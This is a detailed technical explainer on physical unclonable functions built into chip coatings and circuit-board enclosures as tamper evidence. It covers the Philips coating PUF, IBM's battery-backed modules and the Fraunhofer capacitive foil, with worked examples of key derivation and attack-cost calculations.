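# Physical unclonable functions in chip coatings and enclosures as evidence of tampering

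## How a measured fingerprint can reveal tampering

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a physical object whose random manufacturing variation gives a measurable response that is hard to copy or predict. It is a function in the mathematical sense because it maps an input, such as a voltage on a particular wire, to an output, the measured response. No two objects from the same production line respond in exactly the same way, and even the manufacturer could not copy one. The set of measured values that characterizes an object is its fingerprint.

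Most PUFs identify a chip or supply it with a secret key. A smaller line of research uses them to protect hardware from people with physical access to it. In a coating PUF, the random object is a layer on a chip, and sensors in that chip measure it. In an enclosure PUF, the random object is a foil, cover or housing around several components, with the measuring circuit inside. Cutting, drilling or lifting the coating or enclosure changes it, and so changes the fingerprint. Researchers have tried this with a particle-filled chip coating, capacitive foils, radio waves inside a server, light guides and electrical impedance.

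### What a PUF must do, and what a chip's own PUF cannot

The Philips paper *Read-Proof Hardware from Protective Coatings* (Tuyls, Schrijen and colleagues, 2006) sets three requirements for a physical structure that is to guard a secret. The structure must be inscrutable, meaning that no measurement, destructive or not, can accurately reveal its composition. Among other things, this requires it to be opaque. It must be unclonable, so that even someone who accurately knows its composition would find it hard to make a physical copy or a mathematical model that predicts its responses. It must also be tamper-evident, which means that physical damage noticeably changes its responses.

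An object can be very hard to copy and still fail the last requirement. The standard example is a PUF made from static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast working memory inside nearly every processor. Each SRAM cell stores one bit in a loop of transistors whose two halves are designed to be identical. At power-up, tiny differences between the halves push the cell toward 0 or 1, usually the same way each time, and the pattern across thousands of cells identifies the chip.

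The power-up pattern of an SRAM PUF depends only on the transistors in its memory cells. If someone removes the lid of the package, puts a probing needle on the wires that carry data across the chip, or replaces a memory chip next to it, the cells still settle into the same pattern at the next power-up. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019), which describes a capacitive cover built for circuit boards, therefore classes the SRAM PUF as neither tamper-evident nor able to protect the components around it. The paper mentions one exception, an on-chip design that detects certain optical probing attacks while the chip runs, but this design leaves the board and its other components exposed. For a fingerprint to show that somebody opened a device, the random structure that produces it has to be the barrier itself, with no convenient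 way around it.

### Evidence, response and the battery

Tamper-evident protection, such as a seal on an electricity meter, leaves a trace of intrusion that a later check can find. Tamper-responsive protection detects intrusion as it happens and acts on it, for example by erasing keys, or by burning a safe's contents when a drill comes through the door. Tamper-evident protection needs no power while the device is switched off in a warehouse, but it helps only if a person or a circuit makes the check, and by then the intruder may already have the secret. Tamper-responsive protection can save the secret, but it needs a working sensor and power source whenever an attack might come.

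High-security hardware has mostly relied on responding to tampering as it happens. *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* (2018) describes decades of enclosures with battery-backed monitoring. One well-documented example is IBM's 4765, a plug-in server card that handles payment-card PINs and other cryptography for banks. As Immler and colleagues describe it, a flexible polymer envelope printed with conductive tracks wraps the card's security module, and opaque resin encases both. The tracks wind back and forth on four layers and are at most 300 micrometers apart on the most sensitive layer. A circuit inside continuously measures their resistance. If a drill cuts a track, the resistance changes and the circuit wipes the keys.

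The keys sit in battery-powered memory because it can be erased quickly. According to the card's security policy (IBM, 2012), the core secrets are erased in less than a millisecond. The policy also states that the memory chip inverts its contents at intervals, to keep bits that stay unchanged for years from leaving a lasting mark in their transistors. NIST's *Certificate #1505* lists the module as "tamper responding" and gives it level 4, the highest in FIPS 140-2, the US standard for cryptographic modules. The certificate now has historical status because the rules for random number generators changed, not because of any problem with the enclosure.

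The drawbacks all follow from the need for constant power. IBM activates the tamper circuitry at the factory, before it initializes the module, and never turns it off. According to IBM's *PCIe Cryptographic Coprocessor (FC EJ27 and FC EJ28; CCIN 4765)*, a loss of battery power or even a voltage drop triggers a tamper event and permanently disables the card, so IBM warns installers not to lay it on a conductive surface. Temperatures below about −38 °C or above about +90 °C also disable the card permanently, and it is rated to operate only between +10 and +35 °C. Conditions in trucks and aircraft holds can be harsher than in a server room, and a monitoring circuit that is already armed can raise a false alarm in transit. Immler and colleagues report that such devices are therefore typically sent by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs.

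Newer models differ little in this respect. IBM's data sheet for the later 4770 allows operation from +5 to +40 °C and still specifies the insulated box and gel packs. IBM's 2021 installation manual for the 4769 requires the technician to power the card through a USB cable while changing its two coin cells, because a loss of power would erase the device key. A rival HP module that Immler and colleagues took apart used ten batteries.

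An enclosure PUF can remove the need for the battery. While the device is off, the key exists only in the physical details of the barrier, and memory holds no readable copy. At each start, the device measures the barrier again and recomputes the key. If somebody has drilled through the barrier in the meantime, the device can no longer compute the right key, so the damage effectively erases it. Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, list easier handling and higher sensitivity as advantages.

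A battery-backed sensor monitors a device continuously, whereas an attacker can work on an unpowered PUF device for months with nothing measuring the intrusion. Immler and colleagues acknowledge that they must therefore consider physical attacks that older designs could leave out. A check at start-up also cannot protect a device that is already running, with the key in its working memory. Their cover is therefore tamper-evident at power-up and tamper-responsive while the power stays on, because the same electrodes keep measuring and trigger an erasure if the values change.

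### Enrollment and re-measurement

Enrollment is the first trusted measurement, which yields a key or a stored reference. A re-measurement is any later measurement, used to rebuild the key or to compare with the reference. It never matches the enrollment measurement exactly, because amplifiers add noise, temperature shifts the values and materials age. A cryptographic key, however, must be identical to the last bit. Helper data, which is non-secret and stored at enrollment, lets a noisy re-measurement produce the same key.

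A simplified foil with four nodes is enough to show the procedure. Each node here is the measured difference between two neighboring capacitances, so its value can be negative. The readings below are invented, but their scale matches that of the cover by Immler and colleagues. Across 115 covers, the differential values had a standard deviation of 29.6 femtofarads (fF, millionths of a billionth of a farad), while the noise in a single reading was 1.7 fF.

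The device first quantizes each reading by sorting it into one of a fixed number of intervals, each standing for a symbol. For example, the intervals might be 10 fF wide and labeled with letters, from A for −50 to −40 fF up to J for +40 to +50 fF. The enrolled readings of +23, −41, +8 and −12 fF then become H, A, F and D. The device uses these letters to derive its key, then discards them along with the readings. It stores each reading's offset from the middle of its interval as helper data. The reading of +23 fF was 2 fF below the midpoint of H, so its stored offset is −2 fF. At every re-measurement, the device subtracts the stored offset from the new reading before looking up the letter.

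| Node | Enrolled reading (fF) | Stored offset (fF) | Noisy reading (fF) | Noisy reading minus offset (fF) | Drilled reading (fF) | Drilled reading minus offset (fF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +23 (H) | −2 | +24.5 | +26.5 (H) | −31 | −29 (C) |
| 2 | −41 (A) | +4 | −39.2 | −43.2 (A) | −33.5 | −37.5 (B) |
| 3 | +8 (F) | +3 | +9.1 | +6.1 (F) | +7 | +4 (F) |
| 4 | −12 (D) | +3 | −13.4 | −16.4 (D) | −20 | −23 (C) |

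In the noisy reading, node 2 has drifted from −41 to −39.2 fF, crossing the border between A and B. Without helper data, the device would get a wrong letter. Subtracting the offset moves the value back toward the middle of A, and all four letters match those from enrollment. The device can store the offsets in ordinary readable memory because an offset of +3 is possible in any of the ten intervals and so gives almost no information about which interval is correct. Maringer and Hiller describe the leakage from such offsets as negligible when all intervals have the same width.

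In the drilled reading, node 1's value jumps by 54 fF because the hole has cut one of the node's electrodes, and the two capacitances that used to nearly cancel no longer do. Nodes 2 and 4 shift by 7.5 and 8 fF because the damage has altered their electrical surroundings. The letters are now C, B, F, C, and three of the four are wrong. In the real cover, Immler and colleagues found that an unrepaired hole 0.3 millimeters across shifted at least 23 of the 128 differential nodes by 6.6 fF or more.

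Offsets alone do not make a dependable key. Immler and colleagues measured an error rate of up to 0.1 percent per node at room temperature, with intervals slightly wider than those in the toy example. Over 128 nodes, as many as one start in eight would produce at least one wrong symbol. Maringer and Hiller cite targets of less than one failed key in a million, or even in a billion. Designers therefore add an error-correcting code, with further helper data that ties the enrolled symbols to a valid codeword. In the toy example, a code able to repair one wrong letter in four would correct an occasional error but fail on the drilled reading. A code that repairs more errors also corrects more of the changes caused by tampering, so designers have to balance reliability against sensitivity to damage.

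Tuyls and colleagues add a safeguard against someone who alters the helper data instead of the coating. At enrollment a trusted party signs the helper data and also a one-way transform of the key, a value that anyone can compute from the key but nobody can feasibly turn back into it. At each reconstruction the chip takes four steps:

1. It checks the signature on the helper data.
2. It measures its coating.
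3. It combines the measurement with the helper data to get a candidate key.
4. It transforms the candidate and checks the result against the second signature.

If either signature check fails, the chip shuts down permanently. The scheme assumes that the enroller is honest and that the device is untouched at enrollment. A hole drilled before then would become part of the fingerprint.

### A key inside, or a reference outside

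The key never leaves the device, but an outsider can still use its signatures to check for tampering. The IBM 4765 does this with an ordinary stored key. The module signs messages with a private key that a tamper response would make unusable, so a valid signature is evidence that nobody has broken in. IBM's intended uses included computation at a remote site whose owner might profit from tampering with it. A key derived from the device's enclosure can sign messages in the same way, but the outsider learns only whether the device passes or fails. A device that fails may have been drilled, or its foil may have aged past what the error-correcting code can repair.

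The other use of a fingerprint needs no key. An outside verifier, such as an inspector or a regulator, keeps the enrolled readings as a reference and compares new readings with them. For the toy foil, the typical (root-mean-square) difference from enrollment is about 1.5 fF in the noisy reading and about 28 fF in the drilled one, so the verifier would set a threshold between these values. The comparison can also show which nodes' readings changed and by how much, which may help to distinguish a local hole from a slow drift across the whole foil. The verifier can update the reference as the device ages.

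Having a verifier compare readings with a stored reference also creates problems that key derivation avoids. The verifier has to be sure that the readings are fresh and come from the real barrier, because a modified device could send a recording of its old readings. The reference file also becomes sensitive, because anyone who steals it knows what a forged response has to look like. If the same fingerprint also supplies a key, the thief can compute the key.

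With AI hardware, the holder of the device may be the person the verifier worries about. An accelerator package, which is sold and mounted as a single part, typically holds one or more large AI processor dies and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory on one substrate. Very fine wiring joins them, with contacts for power and data underneath and a cooling plate pressed on top. A thief or an intelligence service might open a package to read out a model's weights or a cryptographic key. If a government required the chip to report its location or limit its use, the owner might want to disable the circuit that does this, or extract the signing key so that another machine could answer in the chip's place. A dishonest reseller might want to hide a repair. The owner is the hardest of these people to stop because they have lawful possession, no deadline, and often thousands of identical packages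 to practice on.

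## The Philips coating PUF: a random dielectric layer on a chip

Smartcard makers were already covering their chips with hard, opaque layers before anyone used such a layer as a fingerprint. Some chips also had a sensor that checked for the layer and stopped the chip if it was gone. Tuyls and colleagues explain that this sensor is vulnerable because it sends a yes-or-no signal. An attacker could permanently fix that signal at "yes" with a focused ion beam, an instrument that mills microscopic holes with a stream of charged atoms and can also reroute a chip's wires.

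A chip with a coating PUF computes its key from numbers that only the intact coating can supply, so there is no such signal to forge. R. Posch proposed an "active coating" in 1998, and the Philips team added a measuring circuit, a method for extracting keys and tests of deliberate damage. They intended it for small chips, such as the ones in smartcards, SIM cards and radio-frequency tags, and the security chips in PCs.

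### The coating and its sensors

The coating's base material is aluminophosphate, which is very hard and reacts with few chemicals. The manufacturer mixes in particles of titanium nitride and titanium dioxide and sprays the mixture onto the finished chip. Titanium nitride absorbs light from infrared to ultraviolet, so an attacker cannot look through the coating with a microscope. The particles also differ from the base material in dielectric constant, a measure of how much a material increases the charge that nearby conductors can store. Their sizes, shapes and positions are random, which makes the electrical behavior of each small patch of coating random too.

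The sensors lie directly below the coating, in the chip's top layer of metal wiring. Each covers 120 by 120 micrometers (µm) and consists of two aluminum combs whose teeth interlock without touching. The combs form a capacitor whose electric field reaches up into the coating, where the particles alter it. On similar samples, a laboratory instrument measured an average capacitance of about 0.18 picofarads. The capacitance varies enough from sensor to sensor only if the particles are not much bigger than the gaps between the teeth.

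The useful readings can be taken only from inside the chip. The capacitance depends on exactly where each particle lies relative to the electrodes, so electrodes pressed onto the outside of the coating give different values.

To take them, the chip connects one sensor at a time to an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular electrical beat. The sensor's capacitance sets the pace of the beat, and a counter records how many clock cycles pass during 1,024 oscillations. This count also depends on temperature, supply voltage and the stray capacitance of the circuit itself. The chip therefore takes three counts: *C*ᵢ with the chosen sensor connected, *C*₀ with no sensor connected, and *C*ref with a reference sensor connected. It then computes

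(*C*ᵢ − *C*₀) / (*C*ref − *C*₀).

Subtracting *C*₀ removes the circuit's contribution, and dividing removes any change that scales both sensors by the same factor. Suppose the three counts on a cool chip are 31,000, 20,000 and 30,000 (invented numbers). The ratio is 11,000 / 10,000 = 1.1. On a warm chip the counts might rise to 31,520, 20,300 and 30,500, but the ratio is still 11,220 / 10,200 = 1.1. The method works less well if heat affects one patch of coating more than another.

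### From capacitances to a key

The foil example in the previous section used intervals of equal width. Most readings from a real coating cluster around the average, so equal widths would make the middle symbols far more common than the outer ones, and an attacker would guess the middle symbols first. Tuyls and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of readings across many chips and divide it into eight equally probable intervals, which are narrow near the average and wide further out.

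In effect, the chip replaces each reading with its rank in the population. A sensor whose reading is higher than 40 percent of all readings has a rank of 0.40. Multiplying by eight gives 3.2, which falls in interval 3 of the eight intervals numbered 0 to 7. The middle of that interval is 3.5, so the chip stores +0.3 as helper data. If noise later lowers the rank to 0.37, multiplying by eight gives 2.96, which falls in interval 2, but adding the stored 0.3 gives 3.26 and restores the correct interval. An attacker learns nothing about the interval from the stored number unless they know the distribution of readings better than the manufacturer does.

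Noise still sometimes pushes a reading into a neighboring interval. To limit the resulting bit errors, the chip converts the interval numbers into bits with a Gray code, in which neighboring numbers differ in only one bit. A shift from interval 3 to interval 4 flips all three bits in ordinary binary (011 to 100) but only one in the Gray code (010 to 110).

The chip joins the bits from all its sensors into one string. At enrollment, it picks a random key and encodes it with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits. It then takes the bitwise exclusive-or of this codeword and the sensor string, and stores the result as further helper data. Later, the chip takes the exclusive-or of the stored result and a new sensor string, which gives the codeword with an error wherever the new string differs from the old one. If there are few enough errors, the decoder corrects them and recovers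 the key.

The helper data also include the enrolled value of the reference sensor, and the trusted enroller signs the whole set. If the key is a private signing key, the chip outputs only the matching public key. If it is a symmetric key, the chip must output the key itself once, because both parties need to know it. Tuyls and colleagues propose destroying the output circuit afterwards.

### Results from 36 chips

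Tuyls and colleagues tested the design on 36 chips with 31 sensors each. One sensor on every chip served as the reference, which left 30 for the fingerprint. Because spraying made the coating thicker on some chips than on others, they also subtracted each chip's average from its readings. This correction hides any change that shifts all the sensors equally, but polishing the coating thinner would remove different particles above each sensor.

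Repeated readings of one sensor had a standard deviation of 0.97 oscillator counts, while readings from different sensors had a standard deviation of 18.8. The differences between sensors were therefore about 19 times as large as the noise. For bell-shaped distributions with this ratio, the information-theoretic limit is roughly four reliable bits per sensor. The team extracted three, which gave each chip a 90-bit fingerprint.

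Fingerprints from different chips differed in about half their bits, as random strings should. Repeated fingerprints from the same chip had fewer than four errors. A perfect error-correcting code that tolerated four errors in 90 bits would have left a key of about 66 bits. The paper's practical example is a standard code that turns 63 of the 90 bits into a 45-bit key, leaving the other 27 bits for a second code.

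A 45-bit key is too short for serious use. Anyone with the corresponding public key can test guesses on a separate computer, without touching the coating, and at a billion guesses per second can try all 2⁴⁵ possibilities in about ten hours. More sensors would lengthen the key, and the authors calculate that a 128-bit key needs a 174-bit fingerprint, or 58 sensors.

### What an ion beam changed

To read a signal inside a chip, an attacker can mill a hole with a focused ion beam and fill it with metal, which creates a surface contact for a probing needle. Tuyls and colleagues tested the milling step by using a gallium ion beam to make two holes in the 6 µm coating of one chip, each 100 by 100 µm across and about 1.5 µm deep. The readings of several sensors changed significantly, including some outside the milled areas, because some ions had lodged in the coating and altered its electrical behavior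 over a wider area. The new fingerprint differed from the enrolled one in 14 of its 90 bits. A code designed to correct four errors cannot correct that many, so the chip computes a wrong key and shuts down.

The team also measured how single sensors responded when the beam hit the coating directly above them:

| Beam | Hit area | Depth | Change in reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 100 × 100 µm | 1.5 µm | −40 |
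| Gallium | 15 × 15 µm | 4 µm | −34 |
| Argon | 100 × 100 µm | 1.5 µm | −28 |

All three changes are about 30 to 40 times the ordinary noise. The small, deep hole covers less than 2 percent of the sensor's area, yet it shifted the reading almost as much as the large, shallow one. That is encouraging, since a careful attacker would keep the hole small. But ion beams can mill holes much narrower than 15 µm, and the paper reports no tests of holes that narrow, holes between two sensors, or holes deep enough to pass through a 6 µm coating and reach the wiring.

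Detecting the hole does not by itself protect the key. In the attack the paper analyzes, the attacker drills into the coating, starts the chip and uses a microprobe to capture the damaged fingerprint before the chip shuts down. This fingerprint gives the wrong key, but most of its bits are still correct. The attacker also has the helper data and can search for the correct key among fingerprints close to the damaged one.

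Tuyls and colleagues estimate the number of keys left to try as

*N* ≈ 2^(*n*[*h*(χ) − *h*(*r*)]),

where *n* is the length of the fingerprint in bits, χ (chi) is the share of bits that are wrong in the attacker's reading, and *r* is the share of errors that the code can correct. The function *h* is the binary entropy, *h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). Roughly 2^(*n*·*h*(χ)) strings differ from the attacker's reading in a share χ of their bits, and the enrolled fingerprint is one of them. The attacker need not find it exactly, because the code maps about 2^(*n*·*h*(*r*)) neighboring strings to the same key. Dividing the first number by the second gives *N*.

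χ combines ordinary noise, at rate α (alpha), with damage, at rate ε (epsilon). A bit is wrong if exactly one of them flips it, so χ = α(1 − ε) + ε(1 − α). The paper takes α as 1/30 and *r* as 4/90. It gives a range of 8/90 to 14/90 for ε and uses 11/90 as the average. It states that the attacker has about 2⁵¹ candidates left for a 174-bit fingerprint.

The formula gives a different number. With the stated rates, χ is 0.147, *h*(χ) is 0.603 and *h*(*r*) is 0.262. Multiplying *h*(χ) − *h*(*r*) by 174 gives 59.3, so the attacker has about 2⁵⁹ candidates, some 300 times the paper's figure. If 11/90 already included the ordinary noise, the result would be about 2⁴⁸, which does not match either. The range of damage matters more than this discrepancy, as the following calculations from the same formula show.

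| Case | Fingerprint | Damage rate ε | Keys left to try | Time at a billion guesses per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure printed in the paper | 174 bits | 11/90 | 2⁵¹ | 26 days |
| Same case, recalculated | 174 bits | 11/90 | 2⁵⁹ | 18 years |
| Least damage | 174 bits | 8/90 | 2⁴⁵ | 10 hours |
| Most damage | 174 bits | 14/90 | 2⁷² | 150,000 years |
| Fingerprint of the actual chips | 90 bits | 11/90 | 2³¹ | 2 seconds |

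A thousand machines would cut the 18 years to about a week. The paper's abstract states that an invasive attack "reveals only a small amount of information on the key", but by the paper's own formula the average attack reveals about 69 of 128 bits, and an attack that does less damage reveals more.

A longer fingerprint helps only if a hole also corrupts more bits. All the 174-bit cases assume that a hole corrupts the same share of the fingerprint as on the 90-bit chips. If the designer spreads the extra sensors over a larger area, a hole of the same size may corrupt only the same number of bits. With 11 wrong bits out of 174, the formula gives only about 2³² candidates, hardly more than on the original chip. If the share stayed constant, a fingerprint of about 375 bits, from 125 sensors, would leave the attacker with 128 bits of uncertainty.

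A possible remedy is a wiretap code, which works for the owner's slightly noisy reading but fails for the attacker's more damaged one. Maringer and Hiller say their analysis of such codes can apply to coating PUFs, among other types.

### Why finer particles stop helping

Making the particles finer might yield more bits from each sensor, since more particles can lie in more arrangements. Skoric, Maubach and colleagues (2006) examined this idea in *Information-theoretic analysis of capacitive physical unclonable functions*, using a simplified sensor with the coating between two parallel plates. They describe the coating's fineness by *n*, the number of particles that fit in a straight line from one plate to the other. With a perfect measuring instrument, the information in the coating grows in proportion to √*n* · (log *n*)^(3/2).

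With a real instrument, the benefit of adding particles eventually reverses. A sensor measures the combined effect of all the particles in its field, so their differences average out more as their number grows. The capacitances of different sensors become more similar while the noise stays the same. Skoric and colleagues find that once noise dominates, the number of extractable bits falls as *n* rises. The best particle size therefore depends on the noise, the shape of the sensor and the dielectric constants of the materials.

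Tuyls and colleagues used this model to estimate that each of their sensors held 6.6 bits of information, more than twice the three bits they extracted. To get more bits from a sensor, a designer has to reduce the noise or widen the spread of capacitances, and researchers later tried both.

### Later designs

Three members of the Philips team continued the work at the chip maker NXP. Their patent application, *Sensing Circuit for Devices with Protective Coating* (Van Geloven, Wolters and Verhaech, 2010), describes an older Philips measuring scheme as too sensitive to temperature for some uses. Their circuit places the sensor, a capacitor, in the feedback loop of an amplifier. Neither side of the capacitor then has to connect to ground, which reduces the stray capacitance that affects the reading. They also put a reference capacitor beside the sensor and suggest a metal shield between the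 sensors and the circuits below.

The application covers both deriving a key from the readings and checking the readings against a stored reference. The older Philips scheme already used a separate device to read the chip and check its values against a reference in a central database.

Roy, Klootwijk and colleagues (2009), in *Comb Capacitor Structures for On-Chip Physical Uncloneable Function*, modeled the electric field around the comb sensors and adjusted the composition of the coating until the capacitances varied as widely as possible. The combs need only one step in the last metal layer of a standard chip process. Another US patent, *Physical Structure for Use in a Physical Unclonable Function* (2014), obtains randomness from a rough surface instead. A conductive layer deposited on the surface forms a resistor of random value, and the rough layers can also serve as the insulator of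 a random capacitor.

A decade after the Philips paper, Parvarandeh (2016) noted in *Device and Method with Physical Unclonable Function*, a patent held by the US chip maker Maxim Integrated, that it is hard to make an affordable coating PUF that stays stable for years despite moisture and temperature changes. The Philips paper includes no aging test. The patent proposes an epoxy coating about 3 µm thick, filled with glass or metal beads 1 µm across.

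The most thorough later measurements come from a military university in Munich. Biba, Boche and colleagues (2022), in *Fabrication and Characterization of 2-Bit per Capacitor as Functional Structures*, argue that comb sensors vary so little that even warming of the measuring equipment can change the bits. Most of the particles in a comb sensor act as capacitors connected in series, so each one contributes little to the total capacitance.

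Biba and colleagues therefore changed the structure. They spread liquid glass containing aluminum particles over a silicon wafer, baked it, etched the particles away to leave random holes, and added a metal electrode on top. The capacitance is high in the holes, where the metal lies on an insulator only 5 to 10 nanometers thick, and low elsewhere, where it lies on about 200 nanometers of glass. The share of each capacitor's area taken up by holes thus determines its value. The values ranged from 3 to 36 picofarads with silicon dioxide as the thin insulator, and from 2 to 98 picofarads with titanium dioxide.

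Biba and colleagues made 49 chips on each of three wafers, with 195 capacitors per chip. Each capacitor gave two bits, so every chip had a 390-bit fingerprint, and only 0.21 percent of the bits were wrong. They present two bits per capacitor as a first for coating PUFs, although the Philips team had extracted three in 2006. The error rate is much lower than the roughly 3 percent on the Philips chips, but the comparison is uneven because Biba and colleagues measured their capacitors with a laboratory instrument and a wafer prober, while circuits on the Philips chips measured theirs. They also have a different aim, to identify counterfeit chips in the car industry's supply chain, which does not require the fingerprint to change when a chip is drilled.

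### Why the commercial product was a different PUF

No coating PUF appears to have reached production, although the evidence is indirect. Philips started a business unit for PUFs in 2006 and spun it out as Intrinsic-ID in 2008. An Intrinsic-ID slide presentation by van der Leest, in *Hardware Intrinsic Security, from theory to practice*, lists the coating PUF among the known types and gives "Expensive to produce" as a drawback. The products in the presentation all use SRAM PUFs, which are not tamper-evident.

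An SRAM PUF costs less than a coating PUF because it uses memory cells that a standard chip process already provides, with no extra material or special sensors. According to van der Leest, about one kilobyte of SRAM is enough for a 128-bit key that fails less than once in a billion attempts, even if 21 percent of the cells start up wrongly. By 2013 Pim Tuyls, the lead author of the coating paper, was also at Intrinsic-ID. *Anti-Counterfeiting with Hardware Intrinsic Security*, in which he and van der Leest give an overview of the company's work, concentrates on storing keys with SRAM PUFs. Customers who wanted a cheap, unique key for each chip didn't need a coating, so only those worried about physical intrusion had a reason to pay for one.

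### The unprotected back

One of two questions that Tuyls and colleagues left open is whether the measuring circuit leaks information while it runs. An attacker might infer the readings from the chip's power consumption, its electromagnetic emissions or the time the measurement takes, without damaging anything. The team knew of no such leak and was considering countermeasures.

The coating does not protect the back of the chip. The coating and its sensors are on the front, above the wiring, while the transistors lie below the wiring, at the surface of the silicon. An attacker can turn the chip over, grind the silicon thin and approach the transistors from behind. This leaves the coating intact, and the sensors in the top metal layer cannot detect changes to the silicon behind the transistors. Tuyls and colleagues suggested investigating a similar coating for the back. On a processor mounted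 face-down, as in an accelerator package, the back is the side that points up.

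## The Fraunhofer capacitive foil: an envelope and a cover for circuit boards

A coating over one chip leaves the back of that chip exposed, along with the surrounding memory chips, voltage regulators and wiring. A team at Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security research institute, instead enclosed a whole circuit board in the random layer. *B-TREPID* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2018) presented the first version, a flexible envelope that wraps around the device and contains a fine mesh of electrodes. A circuit inside checks the mesh for cut or touching electrodes and measures the capacitances between the electrodes. It uses these capacitances to derive a key that decrypts the device's firmware.

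The envelope needed a custom manufacturing process, but Immler and colleagues wanted any electronics company to be able to order the 2019 cover. The mesh envelopes in older security modules came from specialized makers, so a buyer depended on one supplier and had to trust it. The cover is a flexible printed circuit board, a thin plastic film with copper tracks that is also used inside phones and cameras. The team now included DSO National Laboratories, a defense research organization in Singapore.

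The full design has a top and a bottom cover with the circuit board between them. Adhesive and screws hold the covers in place, and a vertical structure inside the board blocks access from the sides. There is room for a heatsink under the top cover. A real product would also have hard resin over the assembly, but the team omitted the resin to allow swapping covers on the same measuring circuit. The published tests concern only the top cover, which measures 140 by 140 millimeters.

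### A copper mesh between two shields

The cover is 243 micrometers (µm) thick, about as thick as two or three sheets of paper.

| Layer, from outside to inside | Thickness | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Copper shield | 27 µm | Keeps out interference from the surroundings |
| Bonding and insulation | 52.5 µm | Separates the shield from the electrodes |
| Driven electrodes | 24 µm | Carry the test signal |
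| Polyimide film | 12 µm | Separates the two sets of electrodes |
| Receiving electrodes | 24 µm | Pick up the signal |
| Bonding and insulation | 52.5 µm | Separates the electrodes from the inner shield |
| Copper shield | 12 µm | Keeps out interference from the enclosed board |
| Polyimide film | 12 µm | Carries the inner shield and the wiring |
| Connectors and wiring | 27 µm | Lead to the measuring circuit |

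The cover has 16 driven and 16 receiving electrodes, and each driven electrode crosses each receiving one, giving 256 nodes. The electrodes are long, narrow tracks that wind across the cover, so the two electrodes of a node cross about 1,800 times. Each crossing is a capacitor of about 28 femtofarads, and together they give the node a capacitance of about 50 picofarads (50,000 femtofarads).

The cover's fingerprint comes from imperfections left by etching, which makes the edges and surfaces of the copper tracks slightly rough and their widths slightly uneven. Every flexible circuit board already has this variation, so no randomness is added to the cover, whereas the Philips team had to mix particles into its coating. The variation is very small, however, with a spread of 29.6 fF across the 115 covers, which is about as much as one crossing contributes to a node that has 1,800 of them.

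The tracks and the gaps between them are each 100 µm wide. Two neighboring tracks and the gap therefore span 300 µm, and a hole of that diameter always cuts at least one driven and one receiving electrode. A 200 µm hole always cuts at least one electrode, driven or receiving, while a 100 µm hole may miss them all. The team chose 300 µm because a test rule for payment-card devices implies about the same limit, and because it knew of no commercial enclosure with a finer mesh. Some manufacturers can make tracks as narrow as 25 µm, but a single break or short circuit spoils a cover, so finer tracks lead to more rejects and a higher price.

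Battery-backed envelopes usually measure the resistance of their tracks. Immler and colleagues explain that this would be a poor choice for a device that is sometimes switched off, because an attacker could measure a track's resistance while the device is unpowered and put a matching resistor in its place. Capacitances of a few femtofarads are much harder to imitate, because any added wire or nearby piece of metal changes them. Each electrode also has a capacitance of about 1.8 nanofarads to the surrounding shield, far more than to any other electrode. Removing part of the shield or disconnecting it from ground can disturb the readings so much that the measurement no longer works.

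### Why the circuit measures differences

The random part of the capacitances is hard to use for two reasons. It is less than a thousandth of the total, so a small error in measuring 50,000 fF would hide it. Circuit boards also vary gradually across the panels from which manufacturers cut them. If the copper is a little wider toward one edge of the panel, all the nodes on that side of the cover have higher values, and someone who knows the trend can partly predict them.

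Comparing two neighboring nodes addresses both problems. Neighbors have nearly the same nominal capacitance and are affected nearly equally by any gradual trend, so subtracting one capacitance from the other removes what they share and leaves the local variation. Similarly, a balance can reveal a small difference between two heavy bags without measuring the exact weight of either.

The circuit carries out this subtraction inside the cover. It sends a 33.3-kilohertz sine wave into one driven electrode and the same wave, inverted, into its neighbor. Both waves pass through the crossings to the same receiving electrode, where their currents add up. If the first node has capacitance *C* and the second *C* + Δ*C*, the total current is

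*I* = jω*V* · *C* + jω(−*V*) · (*C* + Δ*C*) = −jω*V* · Δ*C*,

where *V* is the amplitude of the wave, ω (omega) is its frequency in radians per second, and j stands for a phase shift of a quarter cycle. The large term *C* cancels, and the amplifier receives only the few nanoamperes that the difference produces. The phase of this current shows which of the two nodes is larger.

Pairing reduces the 256 nodes to 128 differential nodes. In software, the device then subtracts from each differential value the average of the 16 values that share its pair of driven electrodes. This removes bias caused by the cover's layout and most of the effect of temperature.

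The fixed frequency also helps guard against eavesdropping. In the Philips coating PUF, the oscillator's frequency reveals the capacitance, and Immler and colleagues point out that an attacker might measure that frequency from outside, as other researchers had done with oscillators on programmable chips. The cover's circuit uses the same frequency and measuring time for every node. Its driven electrodes, which lie nearer the outside, carry only the test signal, which is not secret.

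### How many bits a node holds

The values of a differential node across many covers follow a bell curve, as one would expect of a sum of many small random contributions. If the curve has a standard deviation σ (sigma) and the device sorts readings into intervals of width Δ, the Shannon entropy, or average uncertainty, of one node is approximately

*H* = log₂(√(2πe) · σ / Δ) bits.

The constant √(2πe) is about 4.13. Doubling the spread or halving the interval width adds one bit. The difference between two independent nodes has √2 times the spread of either node, which adds half a bit.

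Immler and colleagues first used the formula as a design guide. With a spread of 7.7 fF per node and intervals of 1 fF, a single node would hold 5 bits and a differential node 5.5, which makes 704 bits for the cover. They describe the assumed spread as a close match to the measurements, but the model implies a differential spread of 10.9 fF. The covers had 29.6 fF, nearly three times as much, which benefits the design.

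The intervals cannot be as narrow as 1 fF, because noise would constantly push readings across the borders. The team made each interval 6.58 times as wide as the standard deviation of the noise. With the stored offsets, noise causes a wrong symbol about once in a thousand readings. Averaging ten measurements of each node reduces the noise and allows narrower intervals. For example, with intervals of 3.4 fF the formula gives log₂(4.13 × 29.6 / 3.4), or about 5.2 bits.

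| Setting | Noise | Interval width | Entropy per node | Entropy of the cover | Measuring time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading per node | 1.7 fF | 11.3 fF | 3.45 bits | 442 bits | 38 ms |
| Average of ten readings | 0.5 fF | 3.4 fF | 5.2 bits | 665 bits | 384 ms |
| Average of ten, with allowance for temperature | 0.5 fF | 6.6 fF | 4.18 bits | 535 bits | 384 ms |

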